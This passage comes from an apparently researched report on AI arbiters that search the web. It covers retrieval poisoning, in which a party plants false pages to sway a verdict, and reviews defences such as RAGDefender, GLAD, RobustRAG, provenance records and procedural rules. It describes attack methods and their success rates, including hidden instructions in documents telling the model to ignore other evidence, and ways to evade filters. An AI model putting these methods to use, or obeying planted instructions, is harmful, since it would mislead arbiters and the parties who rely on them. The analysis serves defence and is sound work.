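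*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) introduced RAGDefender, which estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and then removes that many, starting with the passages that most closely match others. The estimate can exceed half, so genuine passages don't have to be in the majority. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one, RAGDefender cut an attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%.

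In one collection, the planted passages had an average similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for the genuine ones. The gap is probably due in part to how Kim and colleagues built their tests. For each question, they used one genuine passage that contained the answer and several that were only loosely related to it, so the genuine passages were unlikely to be very similar. Genuine pages about a single roofing membrane would be much more alike, because distributors often paste the manufacturer's description into their own product pages. If three distributors repeat the two-degree minimum in the same words and the builder has planted one page, a filter that looks for near-copies may discard the distributors' pages and keep the builder's.

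Such a filter also has little to detect when only one page is planted. With one planted document among five, TrustRAG's filter alone reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG, the standard attack, only from 73% to 50%. The complete TrustRAG system reduced it to 9%, because it also has the model write down what it remembers about the question and compare this with the documents. It answered 83% of the questions correctly even when all five documents were planted, so most of those correct answers must have come from memory. A model is unlikely to remember the minimum slope of this membrane, and any figure it remembers may be out of date.

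Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about RAGDefender and made their passages less alike, for example by using synonyms or different sentence structures. These attacks succeeded only 8% to 15% of the time, though the team left stronger ones to future work. None of the existing defences that He and colleagues tested stopped their Fact2Fiction attack.

### GLAD, a filter that looks for outliers

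Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested TrustRAG and RAGDefender against fluent, varied false evidence. They used two benchmarks whose evidence comes from ordinary web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, labelled true, false or half true, and about 248,000 sentences of evidence. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, with six possible labels, and about 627,000 sentences of evidence.

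For each training claim, a language model wrote five sentences supporting a wrong label, each with a different tactic. For a true claim, for example, it wrote one sentence citing an authority that contradicted the claim, another offering an alternative explanation, and another reporting that no records supported the claim. These false sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW collection, but as much as 35.2% of the search results.

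Qazi and colleagues then trained a classifier on this evidence. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was up to 15.2% lower on RAWFC and 46.9% lower on LIAR-RAW than that of the same classifier trained on clean evidence. The 46.9% loss, from 0.280 to 0.148, comes from a single run. Averaged over five runs, the losses were 48% to 50% on LIAR-RAW but only about 7% on RAWFC.

Their own filter is called GLAD. It takes the twenty sentences that the retriever ranks highest, gives each a suspicion score, and passes the ten least suspicious to the classifier. The score has two parts. The first compares meanings, using the same lists of numbers as the retriever:

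geometric suspicion = 1 − (average similarity to the other 19 sentences)

The second compares vocabulary. GLAD sorts the twenty sentences into three groups by the words and two-word phrases they contain, and assumes that the largest group is genuine. Then

lexical suspicion = 0.6 × (distance from the centre of the largest group) + 0.4 × (1 − size of the sentence's own group / 20)

Suppose the largest group has 14 sentences. One of its members, at a distance of 0.2 from the centre, scores 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. A sentence in a group of three, at a distance of 0.5, scores 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64. GLAD rescales both parts from 0 to 1 across the twenty sentences and averages them. Vocabulary alone caught only 17% to 27% of the false sentences, but adding it to the comparison of meanings raised the share caught from 57–78% to 70–86%.

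The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. The figures in brackets are the share of false sentences that each filter removed. Nomic and Qwen are the models that converted text into numbers for the retriever.

| Benchmark and retriever | Clean evidence | No filter | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 (68%) | 0.507 (27%) | 0.570 (85%) |
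| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 (72%) | 0.533 (29%) | 0.563 (86%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 (55%) | 0.151 (35%) | 0.236 (72%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 (54%) | 0.137 (38%) | 0.239 (70%) |

RAGDefender caught 94% of planted passages in one of its designers' tests but only 27% to 38% in the tests by Qazi and colleagues, probably because sentences written with five different tactics are not near-copies of one another. Qazi and colleagues also may not have tested quite the same programs, since they describe both rival filters a little differently than the filters' designers do. For example, they say TrustRAG removes the smaller group rather than the tighter one.

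GLAD's detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because GLAD always discards ten of the twenty sentences, and discarding ten at random would also remove about half of the false ones. When nothing was planted, discarding half the evidence did little harm (F1 changed by at most 0.012), but these benchmarks have dozens of sentences of evidence for each claim. If the claim were about an obscure membrane, GLAD could discard the only copy of the manufacturer's guide.

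The losses in accuracy are also weak evidence of how planted sources would affect an arbiter. Qazi and colleagues put the false sentences only into the evidence that the classifier learned from, and tested it with clean evidence, whereas an arbiter would encounter the planted page while deciding a case. The detection rates apply better to an arbiter, because GLAD filters a set of search results either way. The classifier was also a small one, DeBERTa-v3-base, and scored only about 0.27 on LIAR-RAW even with clean evidence. The attacker did not adapt to GLAD. Someone who knew about it could write false sentences in the vocabulary of the genuine ones, and Qazi and colleagues call testing this the most pressing next step.

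### When the builder wrote most of the pages

GLAD removes passages that differ from the rest, while RAGDefender removes passages that are too similar to each other. Suppose the arbiter in the roof dispute retrieves five pages. The builder wrote three, which all give a minimum slope of half a degree and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The other two, the manufacturer's guide and an honest distributor's page, have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.5 to each of the builder's pages.

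Each of the builder's three pages has an average similarity of 0.70 to the other four pages ((0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4), while each of the two genuine pages averages 0.525 ((0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4). GLAD would rate the manufacturer's guide as more suspicious than any of the builder's pages, and comparing vocabulary would probably make this worse, because the builder's pages form the largest group. RAGDefender would correctly identify the builder's three pages.

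If three honest distributors had instead written the similar pages and the builder had written the two odd ones, all the numbers would be the same, but GLAD would remove the right pages and RAGDefender the wrong ones. An arbiter therefore cannot tell which situation it is in from the similarities alone, and needs to know who wrote the pages.

### Answering from each document separately

Some planted pages try to explain away the genuine evidence, for example by presenting the correct figure as outdated. A model that reads each document by itself is less exposed to this, because the planted page cannot affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. One planted passage can then corrupt only one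 of the separate answers.

RobustRAG helps when most of the retrieved passages are genuine. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model with five retrieved documents. With one planted document, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 27%, and with two, from 93% to 46%. With three, the attack succeeded 63% of the time despite RobustRAG, and with five, 83%.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to check every pair of answers for contradictions, then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then answers from the chosen set alone.

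In one test with GPT-4o mini, the top-ranked document out of ten contained hidden instructions. An ordinary system got 31% of the questions right, and ReliabilityRAG got 60% right. Without an attack, both got about 66% right. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false content. They also prove that their method will almost certainly leave out every planted document if enough documents are retrieved, at most a fifth of them are planted, and the contradiction check rarely errs. If the check never erred, the result would hold for any share of planted documents below half.

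When the builder has written three of the five pages, none of these conditions holds. The builder's pages agree with one another and form the largest consistent set, so ReliabilityRAG would discard the manufacturer's guide. An arbiter without this defence would at least see the guide, and might give it more weight because the manufacturer wrote it.

A party may need even fewer pages when honest sources disagree. Suppose three roofers independently estimate the local cost of a new roof at $11,500, $12,000 and $13,000, and the homeowner plants two pages that both give $20,000. If the system treats different prices as contradictions, no two honest estimates agree, so the two planted pages are the largest set that does. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that genuine documents rarely contradict one another.

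### What happens as the planted share rises

Models that read all the evidence together don't reliably side with the majority either. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as planted evidence replaces genuine evidence. They gave each system three documents about each of 638 claims and replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones. The claims covered politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. Each had one of six labels, from true to false, with an extra label for uncertain claims.

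The attack that did the most damage on average changed key facts in real articles, such as a date, a dose or a name. The table shows the percentage of claims that each system labeled exactly right under this attack.

| Model and method | None altered | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single judgment | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
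| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single judgment | 52.7 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAFTS | 49.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE | 46.2 | 27.1 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, STEEL | 52.5 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 9.4 |

RAFTS writes an argument for each side before judging, SAFE checks individual facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in stages. Asking the model for a single judgment withstood one or two altered documents better than any of these methods, but its score still fell by between 11 and 14 percentage points when one document out of three was altered.

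Counting only exact labels as correct makes some of the falls look worse than they were. On a score that gives partial credit for a nearby label, such as "mostly true" instead of "true", GPT-5.4 with RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100 when one document was altered, so many of its new errors were fairly close to the right label. But for an arbiter, the difference between "true" and "half true" could decide who pays for the roof. Wang and colleagues ran each test only once.

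The same experiment confirms that a defence against hidden instructions may not work against false content. When one of the three documents contained an instruction to ignore the other evidence, GPT-5.4 with STEEL got 52.5% of the labels right, almost as many as with clean evidence. With two such documents it got 53.3%, while the single judgment fell to 7.5%. But when one document contained altered facts instead, STEEL's accuracy fell by 21 points.

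### Estimating which sources are reliable

An arbiter could give more weight to sources that have been right before. Truth-discovery algorithms, developed to merge conflicting databases, estimate each source's reliability from where the sources agree and disagree. They start by treating all sources as equally reliable and taking the most popular answer to each question. They then score each source by how often it gave those answers, recount the votes with more weight for higher-scoring sources, and repeat until the results stop changing.

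When a question has two possible answers and the sources are independent, a source that is right with probability A should get a weight of ln(A / (1 − A)). A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better source outvotes seven of the poorer ones. This weighting is better than counting pages, because a manufacturer's guide could prevail against several anonymous ones.

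Some of these algorithms also look for copying. Two sites that repeatedly make the same unusual mistakes about a membrane probably share an author or a source, because independent sites could make many different mistakes but would agree whenever they were right. The algorithm can then count the two as little more than one site.

These methods need sources that have answered many of the same questions, and one dispute over a roof supplies very few. A service that decided thousands of building cases could build up records for distributors and price guides. But a two-week-old site has no record, and a patient builder could give a site a good record by filling it with accurate information about other membranes and lying only about the one in dispute. The algorithm's first round also depends on popular answers being mostly right, so the builder could skew its results by planting pages on most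 of the questions it uses.

Shen and colleagues use a simpler method, treating the search engine's ranking as a measure of reliability. One version of their system repeatedly draws two of 50 documents at random, favoring those ranked higher, and combines the resulting answers. The first document gets about 10% of the total weight, compared with 0.8% for the 25th. With GPT-4o mini, a document containing hidden instructions did no harm in 50th place but reduced accuracy from 69% to 61% in first place. This approach makes some sense for popular subjects, because search engines have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings, but much less in a data void or in a document store that ranks by similarity alone.

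### Tracing a verdict to a sentence

An operator can look for the text behind a doubtful verdict afterwards, instead of blocking planted pages beforehand. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system, RAGCharacter, that does this by hiding parts of the evidence and asking the model again. Suppose an arbiter has found that the manufacturer approves the membrane for slopes down to half a degree. The system first looks for that answer in the retrieved pages, hides it, and checks whether the finding changes. If the finding stays the same, the system hides whole pages one at a time to see which affects it most. It does the same with the sentences and phrases in that page, then repeatedly halves the most influential phrase until only a short piece of text is left.

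Cui and Liu tested this method against five attacks on six models and scored how closely the text it identified matched the text the attacker had inserted. Average scores for the different attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 out of 1 on one collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a noisier one. Older methods that they adapted to pick out short pieces of text scored between 0.25 and 0.82.

The scores probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because it finds the text it reports mainly by searching for the wrong answer's own words. That works well if the planted page contains the figure "half a degree", but a page that invents an exemption for sheltered roofs may influence the verdict without containing any of the verdict's words. If several pages make the same false point, hiding one leaves the others in place. The system can hide more text in later rounds, but by default it stops after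 three.

Someone also has to suspect the verdict before tracing begins, and the result shows only what the model relied on. If the arbiter had correctly found a minimum of two degrees, tracing would lead to the manufacturer's guide. Tracing is still useful to a homeowner who wants to know which sentence to investigate.

In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini adopted a planted answer in 3% to 10% of cases, while Llama 3 did so in 50% to 92%. But GPT-5 mini's rate was low because it declined to answer in 88% to 97% of cases. An arbiter that declined to answer would still let the builder win whenever the homeowner has the burden of proof.

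### Signatures, archives and edit histories

A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. The reader's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. If someone has changed "two degrees" to "half a degree", the hash is different and the check fails. An industry standard called C2PA uses signatures to attach a record of origin and editing to photographs, videos and some documents.

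An arbiter that could verify the manufacturer's signature on the installation guide could prefer the guide to any number of pages from unknown authors, without counting votes. But the builder can sign a false roofing guide too, and that signature will also be valid. The same is true of the signature on a guide that a dishonest employee of the manufacturer has altered. Most web pages have no signature, so a missing signature is hardly suspicious.

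Web archives can show that a page is older than the contract, but the lack of an early copy shows very little, because archives rarely visit obscure sites and some site owners block them. A builder can also ask an archive to save a planted page on the day of the contract, so that the page looks well established by the time of the dispute.

A public edit history, such as Wikipedia's, records every change with its time and the account that made it. If someone changed the minimum slope a week after the homeowner's first complaint, an arbiter could see this and use the earlier version. But the account may not reveal the editor's real name. A company that runs its own website also controls any edit history it displays there, so that history is much weaker evidence than one an outsider keeps.

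These records make planting less likely but do not rule out honest error. In the earlier example of a page with a 20% chance of being planted, proof that neither party could have planted it would raise the likelihood ratio from 2.8 to 12, but no higher, because the manufacturer can still make a mistake. Even perfect records would add little about the phone call on 3 March, because a signed and dated page in which the builder denies receiving any warning proves that the builder made the denial, and when, but not that it is true.

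## Which rules of procedure make planting less worthwhile?

Software misses many planted pages, so whoever writes an arbiter's rules should also try to make planting less worthwhile. Rules that expose a planted page before the award, or limit its effect, do this better than penalties. A penalty large enough to deter planting on its own would often exceed the amount in dispute.

Suppose a planted page raises a party's chance of winning by g in a dispute worth V. The page costs c to plant, and with probability d somebody catches the party, who then pays a penalty F. Planting pays if

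g × V > c + d × F

If g is 0.3 and V is $10,000, the page is worth $3,000. With a cost of $200 and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $28,000 to deter ((3,000 − 200) / 0.1). The table shows how that figure responds when one term changes. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What changes | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $28,000 |
| Planting costs $2,000 instead of $200 | $10,000 |
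| The page adds 0.1 to the chance of winning instead of 0.3 | $8,000 |
| The chance of detection is 50% instead of 10% | $5,600 |

The formula assumes that a party who gets caught keeps the benefit of the page. If the party is caught before the award, it gains nothing from the page, and the left side becomes (1 − d) × g × V. At a 10% chance of detection, this lowers the penalty needed only slightly, to $25,000, but at 50% it lowers it to $2,600.

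### Why penalties disappoint

Arbitrators can often make a dishonest party pay the other side's costs, but a $28,000 penalty in a $10,000 dispute is hard to imagine. Heavier penalties also give the offenders they don't deter more reason to hide, as Sanchirico (2006) points out in *Detection Avoidance*. Suppose a builder facing a $28,000 penalty can cut the chance of detection from 10% to 5% by spending another $300 to publish the page through a stranger. That saves $1,400 in expected penalties, and the penalty needed to deter the builder rises to $50,000.

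Penalties also require a second inquiry into who did what and why, and a small dispute, such as one over a leaking roof, doesn't justify a long one. In *Evidence Tampering* (2004), Sanchirico mentions a hearing on whether a party had known that the documents it destroyed were relevant, which lasted 23 days and produced 3,000 pages of transcript.

Sanchirico defends American courts' practice of catching few tamperers and punishing them severely. A large penalty can make up for rare detection if the purpose of a trial is to influence how people behave before any dispute arises. But detection matters more if the purpose is to find the truth, because a court can correct only the errors it discovers. The homeowner and the builder want the right answer about one roof, so their arbiter should give detection more weight.

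A simpler penalty is to decide the disputed issue against whoever tampered with the evidence. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, prefers this and separate money awards to letting juries draw their own conclusions from tampering. Suppose the builder has a 50% chance of winning honestly and an 80% chance with a planted page, and loses the case if the planting is exposed. The builder will still plant the page unless the chance of detection exceeds 37.5%. If the builder's chances are 10% and 40% instead, the chance of detection has to exceed 75%. The penalty is therefore weakest against parties with bad cases, who are the most tempted to cheat and have little to lose. The arbiter should also require good evidence of who planted the page, because a homeowner could frame the builder.

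### How the weight of evidence affects lying

Economists have studied how much parties will spend on distorting evidence. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet model an arbiter who must set a number, such as the damages one party owes. Both parties know the true figure and can exaggerate in their own favour, at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. The arbiter expects them to exaggerate and corrects for it.

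To illustrate the result, suppose a new roof really costs $12,000. If the arbiter hears only the homeowner, the homeowner spends $500 on making the price look like $13,000, and the arbiter subtracts $1,000. If the arbiter hears both sides, the homeowner presents $12,500, the builder presents $11,500, and the arbiter takes the average. Each side then spends $125 on exaggeration. A party exaggerates until the next dollar of exaggeration costs as much as it adds to the award. When the arbiter averages the two figures, that dollar changes the award by only 50 cents, so each party exaggerates half as much.

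Planting should follow the same logic: the more weight an arbiter gives to a source, the more a party will spend to falsify it. In this model, if the price of falsification fell by 90%, parties would exaggerate ten times as much. That is worrying because a web page costs so little to publish.

Emons and Fluet also let one party speak first and the other reply. Neither side then needs to exaggerate, because an inflated claim would draw an equally inflated reply and gain little. They admit that the parties might still exaggerate as much as before, because that outcome is also stable. They leave penalties for lying out of the model because, they say, perjury cases are rare and slanted testimony is common.

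Their arbiter has a large advantage over an AI that searches the web, because each piece of evidence comes from a known party. It can therefore subtract $1,000 from the homeowner's figure. An AI that finds a price of $13,000 on a roofing blog can't determine whether to lower the figure, raise it or leave it alone.

### Showing the parties what the arbiter read

Fairness already requires an arbiter to show both parties any outside material it relies on. Showing it before the decision also makes planting less worthwhile. The homeowner may recognise the builder's favourite phrases in an anonymous roofing guide, or ring the manufacturer to ask about the half-degree figure. Even if nobody discovers who wrote the guide, the homeowner can file the real installation instructions, which reduces what the builder can gain from the planted page.

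The arbiter should disclose its queries and every page it opened, because even a page it does not cite can affect its later searches. Twenty searches might produce sixty pages, and a homeowner without a lawyer will not take the time to read them all, so it would help to put the two or three pages on which each finding depends at the top. Even then, disclosure helps people who know nothing about roofs less than it helps those who can afford an expert.

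The arbiter should also save a copy of each page it reads, with the time and the list of search results. Otherwise a party who controls a page can restore the old text before the opponent looks. Storage costs almost nothing, and the copy remains available if somebody becomes suspicious a year later.

A third useful rule would make each party declare any relevant page that it wrote, paid for or asked somebody to change. A dishonest builder may lie, but the homeowner then has to prove only that the declaration was false, which is much easier than proving why the builder published a roofing guide. The builder also has to rely on the silence of any friend or marketing agency that helped. Sanchirico recommends exploiting this kind of weakness, since people who conspire to hide something often fail to cooperate for long.

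Declarations would also identify ordinary advertising, which a company may have published without a dispute in mind. Honest parties will forget to declare some material, particularly a builder with fifteen years of posts on trade forums, so the arbiter should ask about an omission before imposing a penalty.

### Excluding pages newer than the dispute

A cut-off date raises the cost of planting because a party has to publish before knowing whether there will be a dispute. Suppose one roof in twenty leads to a dispute. A builder who needs a separate $200 page for each roof must spend $4,000 on twenty pages to have the right one ready, and that page is worth only $3,000. However, a single page about the membrane's minimum slope would serve for all twenty roofs, so a cut-off date gives much less protection against false claims about products.

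Search engines do not enforce such dates reliably. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 settled forecasting questions and used the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before each question opened. They collected roughly 100 pages per question.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
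|---|---|---|
| gave major information from after the cut-off | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some of the pages had changed since publication. A database of missile tests dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. An old article had a sidebar with new headlines, and a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The percentages are approximate, because a language model did the scoring and it matched human annotators exactly on only 76% of a sample. Pages also leaked less often when the cut-off was recent, as it would be in most disputes. But these websites were not built to deceive, and someone who builds a page for that purpose can give it a false date.

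Filtering by content works better. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing language models' forecasts, filters results by when the events they describe took place. In an audit of a sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cut-off. If such results occur independently, an arbiter that read fifty results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one that contained later facts. The audit did not measure how much legitimate evidence the filter discarded.

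Neither method would catch a backdated roofing guide that mentions no recent events. For that, the arbiter would have to look for archived copies.

A cut-off also excludes genuine new evidence, such as a manufacturer's later warning that the membrane fails on shallow slopes. The rule should therefore limit only the arbiter's own search. If the homeowner finds the warning, they can file it openly, and the builder can answer it.

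### Fixing the sources before the contract starts

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, would go further and fix nearly everything in advance. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he proposes that whoever creates a bet specify the exact version of the language model, the prompt and the sources it may consult. A blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, would store these choices. Traders could inspect them before betting and stay away if they disliked them. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in this field, and he advises blockchain companies.

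Hall argues that settling bets with a fixed model would make manipulation expensive. Nobody can edit a fixed model, so an attacker would have to corrupt the sources or poison the model's training text long before the bet. He considers both more expensive and less certain to work than bribing the people who settle a bet or editing a map. He concedes that attackers could plant stories in the named sources, which would be expensive at major outlets but possibly feasible at smaller ones. He proposes naming several diverse sources so that no single one decides the result.

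The comparison with the map is odd, because traders knew in advance that the altered map of Ukraine would be a source. Fixing the source in advance also shows the parties which source to influence. If a three-year building contract named a small price guide, for example, a party would have three years to befriend the guide's staff.

Named sources can also be late or wrong without any tampering. a16z crypto gives the example of a bet on when a US government shutdown would end, whose outcome depended on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update the site until the 13th, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

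Sanchirico makes the general case for unpredictability. A party who wants to escape liability needs to destroy only one document if that document is known to decide the case, but may have to destroy six if ten are admissible and the opponent needs any five. He compares this to a queen who sends out several identical coaches so that assassins don't know which to attack. The argument applies less well to planting, because a party can add a page that an open search may find without having to remove anything. Unpredictability helps only when the arbiter chooses among sources that are hard for the parties to corrupt.

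A contract can combine the two ideas. Suppose it lists nine reputable price guides, and after a dispute begins the arbiter draws three at random and follows the majority. A builder who has corrupted two of the nine controls the result only if the arbiter draws both, which happens one time in twelve. If the contract had named just three guides, corrupting two would always work. Listing many sources is practical for temperatures and perhaps for prices, but hardly for the minimum slope of a membrane that only one company makes.

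Another drawback of fixing the model and the prompt is that a party can rehearse. The builder can run the same model on draft pages until one produces a verdict in the builder's favor. The contract could instead contain only a hash of the prompt, which would later prove that nobody had changed it. But the parties would then have to agree to a procedure they couldn't fully inspect.

### Giving reasons without helping the planter

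Parties need to know the arbiter's reasons to reply to them. If the arbiter says only that it doubts the membrane was suitable, the homeowner cannot correct a mistake about the slope. But a party that plants sources can use the same reasons to choose which facts to falsify. According to He and colleagues, such reasons raised the success of the Fact2Fiction attack by up to 12.4 percentage points. The researchers call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

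That figure is the gain from concentrating planted texts on the right sub-questions, measured on one system with the smallest of the four main budgets. With the largest budget, the gain was 3 points. A builder who has read the contract can probably guess that the case depends on the slope, so the reasons may help a party less than they would help a stranger.

If there is one hearing and the arbiter gives its reasons only with the final award, the builder can't use them in that case, though a builder with many similar roofs can use them in the next one. The builder can use them in the same case if the arbiter shows the parties a draft and then searches again, or if there is an appeal with a fresh search. Hall's proposal would also let the builder put the dispute to the same model privately and get a fairly good preview of the reasons before the only hearing.

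An arbiter can show the parties its draft reasons fairly safely if it finishes searching and saves the results first. The parties then reply with exhibits filed under their own names, and the arbiter doesn't search again. A builder who learns from the draft that the slope is decisive can still produce a false document, but the arbiter will know who filed it. If a reply makes another search necessary, the parties should see those results too.

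### When both sides plant

PoisonArena, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for competing attackers, doesn't show how well an honest party's planted pages would counter a dishonest party's. Most attacks became much weaker against rivals, but the attackers were all promoting wrong answers, and the researchers left out yes-or-no questions. In an arbitration the question is often yes-or-no, such as whether the membrane was suitable, and one side is right.

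Attackers who moved second and could see their rival's pages usually did better. In one pairing, a weak method succeeded on 10% of questions when both attackers planted at once, on none when it went first, and on 40% when it went second. That method was tested on only 20 questions, so 40% is eight successes, and the strongest method stayed ahead in either order. Still, the result is another reason for the arbiter to stop searching once it has disclosed what it found, because otherwise the party who replies can plant pages in response.

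Chen and colleagues gave each attacker the same number of documents, but a builder may have far more money than a homeowner. Some economists treat litigation as a contest in which spending determines the chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side that does 60% of the spending has a 60% chance of winning. If the dispute is worth $10,000 and both sides can spend freely, each does best to spend $2,500. Each then has a 50% chance, and together they have wasted $5,000. If the homeowner can afford only $500, the builder does best to spend about $1,740 and has a 78% chance of winning.

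This version is too pessimistic because it leaves out whether a claim is true, and true claims are usually easier to support. But it suggests that tolerating planting by both sides would favour the side with more money, and even equal planting would push genuine pages out of the few that the model reads.

### Sending a case to a human

A human reviewer can ring the manufacturer or ask the builder what name the roofing guide's author trades under, which a search can't do. Human time is expensive, so the arbiter has to choose which cases to send for review. If an hour of review costs $150 and one case in five needs it, the average cost is $30 a case, which is reasonable in a $10,000 dispute. That is too much for a disputed card payment of $60, but spending $200 to plant a page is also too much in a dispute of that size, unless the page can be used in many of them.

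Checking whether models disagree is not enough to catch wrong answers, because models that all read the same planted page may confidently make the same mistake. Kota's three models were nearly always right when they agreed confidently, but nobody had planted anything in their sources.

A better test is whether the finding depends on one weak source. The arbiter can remove the page, together with any others that may share its author, and decide the point again. If the answer changes and nobody can establish who wrote the page, a human should review the finding. A planter can try to evade this test by publishing a second page under another name, which takes only a little more work.

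How easily people can overrule the AI also matters. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal by Gensyn, which develops blockchain software for AI, has a fixed model settle bets and lets token holders overturn its answer by a large majority. Gensyn calculates that if the model errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% of the vote, so an attacker would need that share to overturn a correct answer.

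That threshold protects against people who buy votes, but it makes planting more rewarding. Once a planted page has misled the model, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block the correction. Gensyn leaves the problem of manipulated sources for later work. It assumes in its proof that people with money on the outcome cannot influence the model's answer. If they can, the best threshold drops to a simple majority. A human arbitrator reviewing an AI's draft about the roof should likewise be free to reject a finding that rests on an anonymous guide, without proving that the builder wrote it.
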